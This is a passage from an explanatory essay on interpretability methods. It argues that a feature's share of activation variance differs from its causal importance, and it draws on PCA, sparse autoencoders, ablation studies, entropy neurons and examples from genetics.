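# Variance explained and causal importance in neural network interpretability

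## What a share of variance measures, and what it means for a feature to matter

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input a trained neural network represents and how the network uses them to produce an output. A network's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that change from one input to the next. Researchers often start by looking for the patterns along which these numbers change most, usually measured by variance. They study the patterns with a large share of the variance and tend to treat the rest as noise. They also judge a method for splitting the activity into parts by how much of the variance the parts explain together. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that researchers who work this way assume the variance a signal explains is a good proxy for its importance.

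Suppose that some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, accounts for 1% of the variance in one layer of a language model. Whether someone explaining the model's behaviour can ignore that property depends on what the 1% measures and on what it means for a property to matter. In at least one well-studied case, a small share of a model's activity had a large effect on its behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns in the company's model Claude, each tied to a word the model might use, which together make up less than a tenth of its internal activity. With those patterns deleted, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. A tenth is much more than 1%, though, and many small patterns probably do nothing.

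### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it maintains a vector called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

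An *activation* is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, this vector has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space and a long text gives a cloud of points. A *direction* is a vector of length one in that space. The coordinate of an activation $x$ along a direction $u$ is the inner product $u \cdot x$. For most directions, this coordinate depends on all 768 entries of $x$.

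A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents: that the text is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. Much of the field assumes that features correspond to directions. In the version that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt for their survey, an activation is a weighted sum,

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the present input and $w_i$ is the vector along which the network writes it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report good support for the view that some concepts work this way. The stronger view, that all of them do, is false for some models.

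The total variance of $h$ is the sum of $\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j)\, w_i \cdot w_j$ over all pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself. The separate contributions $\mathrm{Var}(f_i)\,\|w_i\|^2$ add up to the total only if the cross terms sum to zero, as they do when the features are uncorrelated or their vectors are orthogonal. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, in which case the vectors cannot all be orthogonal, and the properties of real text are seldom uncorrelated. A feature's share of the variance therefore depends partly on how the cross terms are divided among the features.

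### How to compute a share

Directions are easier to handle. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation over some collection of inputs. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\right],$$

and the variance along a direction $u$, the average squared distance of the coordinate from its mean, works out to $u^\top C u$. Adding up the variance along any full set of perpendicular directions always gives the same total, the trace of $C$. The share of $u$ is therefore $u^\top C u \,/\, \mathrm{tr}(C)$.

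Principal component analysis (PCA) picks directions greedily. The first principal component (PC) is the direction of greatest variance, the next is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to it, and so on until the dimensions run out. These directions are the eigenvectors of $C$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ equals the variance along its component, so the leading $k$ components hold a share

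$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_D}$$

of the total in a layer with $D$ dimensions. PCA owes much of its popularity to a further fact: no other choice of $k$ directions permits a linear reconstruction with a smaller average squared error. The network's output appears nowhere in the calculation.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and three inputs produce the activations (−10, 1), (0, −2) and (10, 1). The mean is (0, 0). The squares of the first coordinate sum to 200 and those of the second to 6, and dividing by three gives variances of 66.7 and 2. The products of the two coordinates sum to zero, so the covariance matrix is diagonal and the two axes are the principal components. The first accounts for 200/206, or 97.1%, of the variance, and the second for 6/206, or 2.9%. A researcher who wanted to keep 95% of the variance would keep the first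 coordinate and drop the second.

R-squared applies the same arithmetic to a prediction. For a quantity $y$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat{y})^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average.

PCA can never return more components than the layer has dimensions, which is a handicap if features outnumber dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues give this as a key reason why the field turned to the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the usual equations:

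$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list $z$ of mostly zero entries ($\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero). The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each scaled by its entry in $z$. The columns form the SAE's *dictionary*. Each entry and its column make up a *learned feature*, which may or may not match a feature the network uses. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few entries active. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) train dictionaries with four times as many columns as the layer has dimensions and allow 64 active entries at once.

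The standard score for the result is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. It is one minus an R-squared pooled over all the coordinates. (The mean in the denominator is easy to lose track of. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains with an error divided by the raw squared length of each activation, then evaluates with the centred formula.) FVU is also a weighted average: take the unexplained fraction along each principal component, and weight it by that component's share of the variance. If the past-tense property had a component to itself, a dictionary that lost it altogether and rebuilt everything else perfectly would have an FVU of 0.01. Its makers would report 99% of the variance explained.

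A single learned feature can explain a small share of the variance even when its subject is central to the task. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined the activation from which a model must supply the right name in a sentence that mentions two people. The whole SAE explained 99.7% of the variance there, and the most active feature explained 25%. The feature most selective for names explained 3.4%, and all fifteen features that the researchers interpreted as carrying name information together explained 30.7%. Some of the remaining variance may also concern names, in a form that the SAE's units do not isolate.

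### Compression, prediction and intervention

Someone who says that a component "explains the variance" might be answering any of three questions. The compression question is how accurately a short description can rebuild the activations. The prediction question is how well a person who knew the component's value could guess some outcome, such as the model's next word. The intervention question is how the outcome would change if the component took a different value. PCA shares and FVU measure compression, and the R-squared of an outcome measures prediction. All three are calculated without changing the component's value.

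The two-dimensional layer shows that a feature can matter a great deal for compression and prediction but have no causal effect. Suppose the next layer computes a score $s = 5x_2$ and does not use the first coordinate. The three scores are then 5, −10 and 5. The first coordinate matters most for compression because it has 97.1% of the variance. It also predicts the score perfectly, though not linearly. A straight line fitted to the data has an R-squared of 0, but the curve $0.15x_1^2 - 10$ gives all three scores exactly. Yet setting $x_1$ to any other value leaves the score unchanged, because the score depends only on the coordinate with 2.9% of the variance. These numbers were chosen to make the contrast extreme, but something similar happens in real networks because two quantities that a network computes from the same input tend to be statistically related, whether or not later layers use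 both.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a small language model that, at one stage of training, did worse than chance at choosing between names. The researchers found a direction in its activations from which they could read whether a name had already occurred. Removing more and more of this direction made the behaviour steadily worse, while removing random directions changed little. If the direction had carried the harmful signal, removing it should have helped. The direction therefore affected the behaviour, but the ease of reading the property from it did not show whether it helped or hurt.

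Researchers train classifiers called *probes* to read a property off the activations. Sharkey and colleagues explain that a successful probe establishes a correlation, and they recommend using it only to generate hypotheses for an intervention to test. Shi and colleagues use the same logic to rank claims about features on a six-level scale. The claim that a property is readable from the activations is near the bottom, and claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring the change in behaviour.

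A feature matters, in the interventional sense used here, to the extent that changing it would change what the model does. How much it matters always depends on the outcome, the range of inputs and the size of the change. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes the importance of a direction as its variance times its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes per unit of movement along it. PCA measures only the variance. For a linear readout, the sensitivity is the slope, and the exact formula squares it. In the toy layer, the second coordinate contributes $5^2 \times 2 = 50$, the whole variance of the score, and the first contributes $0^2 \times 66.7 = 0$.

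### Ablation, patching and the choice of outcome

Researchers mostly intervene on a model in two ways, ablation and activation patching. *Ablation* removes a component by setting it to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input, then runs the rest of the model. *Activation patching* copies a component's value from a run on one input into a run on another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying a component from the Italian run into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, then the difference between the answers depends on something the component carries. This test can't detect a component that encodes only that the answer is a city, because its value is the same in both runs and copying it changes nothing.

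Gurnee and colleagues used a similar swap to compare two parts of one representation. They split the vector with which Claude represents a concept into a piece built from the word-linked patterns, which held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They then asked Claude to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped the chosen item for another as it did so. Swapping along the word-linked piece brought the substitute into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Because the researchers had rescaled all the changes to the same magnitude, these figures show how sensitive the model is to each piece, not how much each piece contributes at its natural size. The deletion experiment, in which multi-step reasoning collapsed, is better evidence of that contribution. Both techniques have biases.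 For example, an intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce.

An intervention also needs an outcome to measure. The most common is the *loss*, or cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 tokens. Delisle and Tan define the importance of a learned feature as the rise in loss when they set that feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, removing a single feature can raise perplexity by 17%, or the loss by about 0.16. For narrow tasks, researchers often prefer a difference in output scores, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", because it excludes all other possible outputs.

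To test a whole dictionary, they put the reconstruction in place of the original activation and compute the share of the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) sets activations to zero for the ablated baseline, and *SharedSAE* sets them to their mean. This choice can change the score substantially. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the model intact, 3.5 with the reconstruction, 8.0 with zeros and 5.0 with the mean. The same dictionary then recovers 90% of the loss with the zero baseline and 75% with the mean baseline.

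How much of a layer matters also depends on which outcome is measured. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, compressed GPT-2's activations into as few coordinates as possible for each of several purposes. At a middle layer, six coordinates predicted the model's uncertainty about the next token with an R-squared of 0.72, but keeping perplexity within 15% of the intact model's took 384 coordinates.

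### The same problem in genetics

Long before there were neural networks to interpret, geneticists found that a factor's share of variance can differ from its causal importance. The *analysis of variance*, which R. A. Fisher developed, splits the variance of an outcome into parts credited to each factor and to their interactions. In a trial of several seed varieties under several fertilisers, one part of the variance in yield reflects differences between the varieties' averages, and another reflects differences between the fertilisers' averages. The interaction part reflects how some varieties respond to a given fertiliser more than others do.

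*Heritability* is a share of this kind. Write a trait as the sum of a genetic and an environmental contribution, $P = G + E$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(P) = \mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(E) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,E),$$

and where the covariance is zero, heritability in the broad sense is $\mathrm{Var}(G)/\mathrm{Var}(P)$. The covariance term is the same nuisance that correlated features create in a layer. Heritability concerns differences among the members of one population in the environments they happen to have. A heritability of 0.6 does not mean that genes produce 60% of anyone's trait, and a gene that everybody carries adds nothing to the figure, however badly people would fare without it.

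Geneticists met the problem first because they had to rely on variance. They could observe people's traits and family ties but could not alter people's genes, and could seldom assign them environments, so they estimated shares of variance from the resemblance of twins and other relatives. The temptation to infer causes from those shares was strong, and Richard Lewontin's critique of the practice in the 1970s became the classic one. Interpretability researchers are better placed because they can change any number inside a network they have access to and run it again. But the shares they rely on are less directly related to effects, since a PCA share or an FVU divides up the variance of the activations rather than the variance of an outcome, as heritability does.

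### Where interpretability relies on variance

Researchers usually choose how many principal components to keep by setting a target, such as 95% of the variance, and stopping when the components reach it. They also plot activations along the first two components and look for clusters. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to classify its inputs by two properties, one simple and one complicated, and it learned both without error. Along the top components, the activations formed clear groups by the simple property but showed no clear order by the complicated one. Someone who saw only that plot could easily conclude that the network had learned just the simple property. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of the plotted layer, and the rest of the variation there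 doesn't affect its behaviour.

PCA is no longer the main tool for analyzing language models, but variance is still used to score SAEs. Delisle and Tan name variance explained and ablation damage as the two primary ways of evaluating them. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports the fraction of variance explained alongside two other automatic measures, sparsity and loss recovered. Loss recovered involves intervening on the whole reconstruction at once, so it can show that the dictionary left out something the model needs, but not which of the dictionary's learned features the model depends on.

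## A feature can vary little and still have a large effect

In the two-dimensional layer of the previous section, the coordinate with 2.9% of the variance determined the whole score because the next layer did not use the other coordinate. In real networks, later layers usually respond to many directions at once, more strongly to some than to others. Whether the directions rank in the same order by effect as by variance depends on how unequal those responses are.

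### Variance times squared sensitivity

Let $y = f(x)$ be a single number that the network computes from an activation $x$, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Close to the mean activation $\mu$, a straight-line approximation gives

$$y \approx f(\mu) + g^\top (x-\mu),$$

where the gradient $g$ lists the slope of $y$ along each coordinate at $\mu$. The first term is constant, so all the variance comes from the second:

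$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\left(g^\top(x-\mu)\right)^2\right] = g^\top C\, g.$$

Writing $g$ in terms of the principal components $u_j$ removes the cross terms, because the coordinates along different components are uncorrelated. With $s_j = g^\top u_j$ for the sensitivity to component $j$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \lambda_1 s_1^2 + \lambda_2 s_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_D s_D^2.$$

Each component contributes its variance times its squared sensitivity. PCA ranks the components by the first factor alone. A low-variance component overtakes a high-variance one when its advantage in sensitivity is greater than its disadvantage in standard deviation, as in this example:

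| | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 10 | 1 |
| Output weight (sensitivity) | 0.1 | 3 |
| Share of activation variance | 99% | 1% |
| Contribution to output variance | 1 | 9 |
| Share of output variance | 10% | 90% |

Component 2 has a tenth of component 1's standard deviation, but the output is thirty times as sensitive to it. A researcher who kept only component 1 would keep 99% of the activation variance but lose 90% of the variance in the output.

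The same computation could also have the opposite shares of variance. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves the output unchanged on every input, but component 2 then holds 99% of the activation variance. Penalties on large weights and the rescaling steps inside a language model limit how freely training can increase one and decrease the other, but the output alone does not determine the coordinate's scale or its weight.

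The formula is exact only if $f$ is linear. If $y = x^2$ and $x$ averages zero, the slope at the mean is zero, so the formula gives $x$ no effect even though $y$ depends only on $x$. Averaging $g^\top C\, g$ over many inputs is safer. For normally distributed activations, that average is never smaller than the true variance of the output.

### The same product in genetics

Geneticists use this formula for a single genetic variant. A person carries zero, one or two copies of it. If its frequency in the population is $p$ and the two copies are independent, the number of copies has variance $2p(1-p)$. If each copy adds $a$ to some trait, the variant contributes

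$$2p(1-p)\,a^2$$

to the variance of the trait. A variant with $p = 0.5$ and $a = 1$ contributes 0.50. One with $p = 0.001$ and $a = 10$ contributes only 0.20, although it changes its carriers ten times as much per copy. It would need an effect of almost 16 to draw level. Large effects and low frequencies also tend to go together, as Price, Spencer and Donnelly (2015) explain in *Progress and promise in understanding the genetic basis of common diseases*, because natural selection tends to stop variants that strongly affect health from becoming common.

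Genetic variants near a gene can explain little of the variance in cholesterol even when drugs that target the gene's product lower cholesterol substantially. Statins inhibit the enzyme encoded by the gene *HMGCR*, and a newer class of drugs blocks the product of *PCSK9*. Both lower LDL cholesterol, a major cause of heart disease. In *Predicting the effect of statins on cancer risk using genetic variants*, Carter, Vithayathil and colleagues (2020) used sets of variants near these genes that explained 0.4% (*HMGCR*) and 1.2% (*PCSK9*) of the variance in LDL cholesterol. One standard deviation of LDL cholesterol was 39 mg/dL, so the *HMGCR* variants accounted for a standard deviation of about 2.5 mg/dL. An intensive course of statins typically lowers LDL cholesterol by around half, or 65 mg/dL for someone who starts at 130 mg/dL.

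The drug has a much larger effect than the variants because it changes the enzyme's activity much more. In the formula, the natural variation is small but the sensitivity is not. *Assessing the safety of lipid-modifying medications among Chinese adolescents*, which used other variants, put the shares at 0.54% for *HMGCR* and 0.27% for *PCSK9*. It also estimated that lowering LDL cholesterol by one standard deviation through the *HMGCR* variants cuts the odds of coronary artery disease by about a third. The genetic figures are only a rough guide to the drugs' effects because a variant acts over a lifetime. Carter and colleagues put the short-term effect of statins on coronary disease at around a third of the genetic estimate.

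Price and colleagues use such cases to argue against what they call a common misconception, that a gene region explaining less than 1% of a trait's variance is too weak to be a useful drug target. They treat statins as a positive control because the drugs were known to work before genetic studies found the gene. The example shows that explaining a small share of variance doesn't rule out a large effect. But because it was chosen for its success, it is little evidence of how often regions that explain little variance are good targets.

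### Batting, aspirin and effects that add up

Component 2 in the table had a small share of the activation variance and a large share of the output variance. A factor can also have a small share of the variance of the outcome itself and still matter a good deal. The best-known example comes from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, calculated how much of the variance in whether a major-league batter gets a hit, in a single time at bat, is due to differences in skill between batters. He took the batters' true averages to have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025. A yes-or-no event with probability 0.27 has variance $0.27 \times 0.73$, so the share is

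$$\frac{0.025^2}{0.27 \times 0.73} \approx 0.003,$$

or about a third of 1%. Abelson had asked the psychologists at Yale to guess the figure, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%. Comparing only good and bad batters hardly helps. A batter who averages 0.320 gets almost half as many hits again as one who averages 0.220, yet the difference between them explains about 1.3% of the variance.

Abelson's explanation was that the effects of skill accumulate. A batter bats hundreds of times in a season, and a team scores by combining hits. Averaging over $n$ independent times at bat divides the chance part of the variance by $n$ and leaves the skill part unchanged. With his figures, skill accounts for 14% of the variance in batters' averages over 50 times at bat, and for 61% over 500. James Hanley, a biostatistician, drafted a reply in 1986 and found little paradox in this. He argued that a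 single yes-or-no outcome is inherently hard to predict, and that Abelson should have brought in accumulation at the start.

Language models also produce their output in many small steps. A feature that makes each word choice slightly more formal could explain almost none of the variance in any one token and still have an obvious effect over a page. But this argument applies only when the effects build up in the same direction. Abelson excluded variables that act only once, so it doesn't apply to a feature that slightly changes a single multiple-choice answer.

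A cause can also explain little of the variance because the outcome is rare. The teaching page *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* cites Rosenthal's 1990 analysis of an aspirin trial, in which the drug roughly halved the risk of a heart attack but explained 0.11% of the variance. The share was this low because almost nobody in either group had a heart attack. A drug that half the people take explains 0.17% of the variance if it lowers a risk from 2% to 1%, but 17% if it lowers the risk from 80% to 40%. Whether the drug is worth taking depends on how harmful a heart attack is, which the calculation doesn't include.

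### Often a small share is just a small effect

Explaining a small share of the variance is still not a sign of importance. In the studies that Price and colleagues review, most of the genetic variants multiply the odds of a disease by 1.1 or less. The 108 gene regions then linked to schizophrenia together explained about 3% of the variance in susceptibility. These regions are weak predictors of who falls ill, though some of them may lead to a drug.

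Many low-variance directions in networks seem to have little effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) collected activations from a Qwen model and a Llama model on 200 prompts. The singular values of the covariance matrix fell close to zero after the first 50 to 140 dimensions, and the paper describes the remaining directions as inert, meaning they had no measurable influence on the output scores. It probably overstates how many directions are inert. If each prompt supplied one activation, at most 199 directions could have any variance, so thousands of others would have none in this sample even if the model used them on other text.

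More generally, a low-variance direction chosen at random is likely to have little effect on the model's output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) estimates that, on narrowly constrained prompts, the part of the residual stream tied to the model's next prediction has fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands. If the output responds to so few dimensions, a random low-variance direction will usually have low sensitivity too. Anyone who claims that a particular low-variance direction matters should therefore show this by intervening on it.

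### Rare features cost a dictionary almost nothing

A feature can also vary little because it is usually absent. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens and, when active, adds a vector of length $m$ to the activation. An SAE that omits it and rebuilds everything else correctly has an average squared error of $p\,m^2$, so

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{p\,m^2}{\mathrm{tr}(C)}.$$

Suppose a layer has total variance 100 and a feature of length 10 is active on one token in 100,000. Omitting the feature raises the fraction of variance unexplained by only 0.00001. But on the tokens where it is active, the missing component is as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean, so the reconstruction there may be useless. Including a feature a tenth as long that is active on 1% of tokens reduces the error ten times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training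 to reduce the error favours the more common one.

Replacing variance with loss does not solve this problem, because the usual loss is also an average over tokens. Suppose omitting the rare feature raised the loss by 5 on every token where it was active, making the right token about 150 times less likely. The average loss would rise by only 0.00005. In the earlier example of loss recovered, where the zero baseline was 5.0 above the intact model, the score would fall by a thousandth of a percentage point. A researcher relying on both scores would therefore miss a feature that responds to a rare trigger phrase and changes the model's behaviour. A test restricted to the tokens where the feature is active would detect it, but the researcher would need to know which tokens those are.

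### Do a few very large causes do most of the work?

Some people think rare, large causes are the usual case. The blogger tailcalled argues this in *Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals*, starting from the observation that many causes multiply each other. An epidemic needs both a germ that spreads and people to catch it, and a business needs both an entrepreneur and an opportunity. Products of many factors tend to follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and they can differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of these products on the rest of the world mostly add together, so on this view a few enormous causes account for nearly all of the total, even though small causes are far more numerous.

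In a later post, *Information-orientation is in tension with magnitude-orientation*, tailcalled argues that ordinary statistics will miss these causes. Suppose that $N$ cases have a value higher than the normal level $X$ by an amount $\beta$. Their total effect is $\beta N$. If the noise is proportional to the level, a statistician does better to work with logarithms, and the strength of the signal is then roughly

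$$\frac{\log(1+\beta/X)\,\sqrt{N}}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on the log scale. Compare 10,000 cases at twice the normal level with 100 cases at about a thousand times that level. They are equally easy to detect, but the 100 cases have ten times the total effect.

This is a fair criticism of statistics on a log scale, but variance on the ordinary scale has the opposite bias because it squares the effects. In a population of a million that includes both groups, the 10,000 mild cases contribute about $0.01X^2$ to the variance and the 100 extreme cases contribute about $100X^2$. A ranking by variance would put the extreme group first, with a contribution ten thousand times as large.

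How much work the largest causes do depends on how wide the lognormal is. Suppose there are many independent causes, all equally frequent, with lognormal effect sizes. The standard formulas give the following shares for the largest 1% of them:

| Standard deviation of log effect | Share of total effect | Share of squared effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 3% |
| 1 | 9% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 95% |

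In the first row, the largest causes do not stand out from the rest. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *how much does performance differ between people* raised this objection to a similar argument, saying that narrow lognormal distributions are practically indistinguishable from normal ones, so multiplying factors together does not establish a heavy tail. In the last row, the tail is heavy, but the largest causes also account for nearly all of the variance in the outcome, so ranking by variance would easily find them.

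A ranking by variance explained misses heavy-tailed causes only if they are rare enough to offset the squaring of their effects. A rare cause with probability $p$ and effect $a$ contributes about $p\,a^2$ to the variance, so a cause that is 100 times rarer needs an effect 10 times larger to rank the same. Whether effects grow that fast with rarity is an empirical question. In common diseases, the evidence up to 2015 was mostly against the sparse picture. Price and colleagues report that sequencing studies had looked for rare variants with large or moderate effects and found few, while common variants with tiny effects, probably thousands per disease, explained roughly half of the heritability estimated from twins. Rare variants may account for part of the rest. For networks, tailcalled's argument is at most a reason to look at extreme cases one by one, since it rests on analogies and on the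 model above.

### Truth directions

Research on whether language models represent the truth of a statement has produced some of the clearest figures on how little variance a readable feature can have. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 4,096 dimensions per layer. At layer 25, they measured the share of variance along each probe's direction and along the perpendicular direction with the most variance.

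| Task | Truth direction | Largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact about a city | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

One-operation arithmetic shows this most clearly. Correct and incorrect sums separate visibly along a direction with 1% of the variance, while a perpendicular direction with 33% reflects something other than correctness. Still, the truth direction holds about 40 times as much variance as an average direction in a space of this size.

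The other low figures are weaker evidence. With three operations, or when the model must count over five cities, true and false statements overlap heavily along the probe's direction, so the share may be small partly because the model hardly represents the answer there. Poulis and colleagues also did not analyse the model's outputs, so their figures do not show whether the model uses these directions when it answers.

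### Entropy neurons

Two lines of work from 2024 do include interventions, but they concern sensitivity, the other factor in the formula. In both, researchers started from directions that the model's output matrix barely converts into scores, which looks like low sensitivity, and found that the directions matter anyway. Sensitivity here is judged by the matrix's *singular values*. A matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, and the singular value of each is the factor by which the matrix stretches a step along it. Singular values are properties of the weights and do not depend on how much the activations vary along those directions, so a direction with a tiny singular value can have a large or small variance.

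*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines *entropy neurons*. A neuron here is one entry in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, and it adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. Entropy neurons are in the last block and have unusually large output vectors, but these vectors lie almost entirely in directions that have very little direct effect on the token scores. In GPT-2 small, the last dozen or so of the unembedding matrix's 768 singular values are close to zero, and entropy neurons write to the corresponding directions.

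Entropy neurons affect the output through *LayerNorm*, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before the output matrix. Suppose the part of the vector that influences the scores has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular piece of length 4. The total length is now 5, so LayerNorm divides by 5 instead of 3, and every difference between scores shrinks to three fifths of its size. If the best token led its only serious rival by 4, it now leads by 2.4, and its probability drops from 98% to 92%. The model is less confident, but the order of the tokens does not change.

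To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with LayerNorm's divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The largest effect appeared on repeated text, where a model can be very sure of what comes next. Holding one neuron down to its earlier average during the repetition reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong.

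Later work supports a role for entropy neurons but also limits it. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) removed them in four models and found that answers shifted from facts stored in the model towards information in the prompt. In Phi-1.5, the overall shift was larger than at least 99% of those produced by removing random sets of the same number of neurons. The shifts were modest in absolute terms, with scores from 2% in Pythia-1.4B to 6.2% in Llama-3-8B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. This training noticeably changes the models' confidence, but the entropy neurons were largely the same before and after, so they do not explain the change.

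### Dark signals

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) examined a wider band in the LLaMA 2 models, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the output matrix. Cancedda called activity there "dark" because it would barely show up when the residual stream is converted into token scores, the usual way of inspecting it. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing this activity from the output of an early feed-forward block raised the loss far more than removing the same number of random directions, which suggests that the activity isn't just noise.

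Most of the damage came from disrupting an *attention sink*. The weights that the attention mechanism assigns to earlier tokens must add up to one, even when none of those tokens has useful information, so models put the spare attention on the first token. Cancedda found that an early block marks this token with a very long vector that is almost entirely dark. The sharp penalty disappeared when he swapped dark components between texts at every later token but left the first token alone, and it came back when he removed them from the first token only. When he kept the dark band and removed another 25% of the directions after layer 12, all with larger singular values, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

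Neither result is an example of a low-variance feature with a large effect. The vector on the first token is enormous, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that the near-zero directions hold a substantial part of the residual stream's length in general. An SAE has to use learned features on them to reconstruct the stream well. Removing some of those features changed the uncertainty of the model's predictions, though others in the same subspace behaved differently. Both results do show that sensitivity has to include every route to the output, because a calculation that uses only the output matrix would have given these directions a value close to zero.

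Cancedda's swap experiment suggested that dark signals have little effect after the first token, but this may understate their role. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) uses the dark part of later tokens to estimate how far a model is relying on its context, which fits the shift towards the prompt that followed the removal of entropy neurons. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues for a broader role, but also lists earlier studies that found little harm from removing these directions. One of those studies checked whether the top-ranked tokens stayed the same, and another measured task accuracy. Both measures can miss a change in confidence that leaves the ranking intact, but the loss reflects it. It also matters where the directions are removed. Deleting the small singular values from the output matrix leaves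 the length of the activation unchanged, so LayerNorm still divides by the same amount, but deleting the directions from the activation before LayerNorm changes the divisor.

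## The shares change when the inputs change

A component's share of the variance depends on the inputs used to compute it, such as a few million tokens of web text. Suppose that a model adds the same vector of length $m$ to its activations whenever the text is in French. If a fraction $p$ of the tokens are French and this feature is uncorrelated with everything else, it contributes $p(1-p)\,m^2$ to the total variance. The contribution is $0.25\,m^2$ in a corpus that is half French and about $0.001\,m^2$ in one where one token in a thousand is French. In an entirely French corpus, the contribution is zero, although the model may need the feature for every word it writes. The network is the same in all three cases. Even leaving out the first token of each text can change the shares.

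### Lewontin's argument

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of his 1974 paper, Lewontin (2006) argued against the belief that a trait's heritability shows how far a change of environment could alter it. He wrote that a trait can have a heritability of 1 in some population and a simple environmental change could still transform it, since otherwise nobody could treat an inborn error of metabolism.

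He started with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks fairly measures his contribution. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd, because the wall needs both. Genes and environment are like the second pair of men, so it makes no sense to credit a certain number of inches of a person's height to each.

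The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) examines when responsibility can be divided in this way. It can be divided between forces on a particle. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 2 units and an electric field alone would accelerate it by 1 in the same direction, the two together accelerate it by 3, and gravity's part is two thirds. Even here, a share of variance would not give this answer. Across particles subject to the same gravity but different electric fields, gravity accounts for none of the variance in acceleration.

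Geneticists had tried to get round the difficulty by asking about differences between individuals. The analysis of variance writes an individual's deviation from the population mean $m$ as

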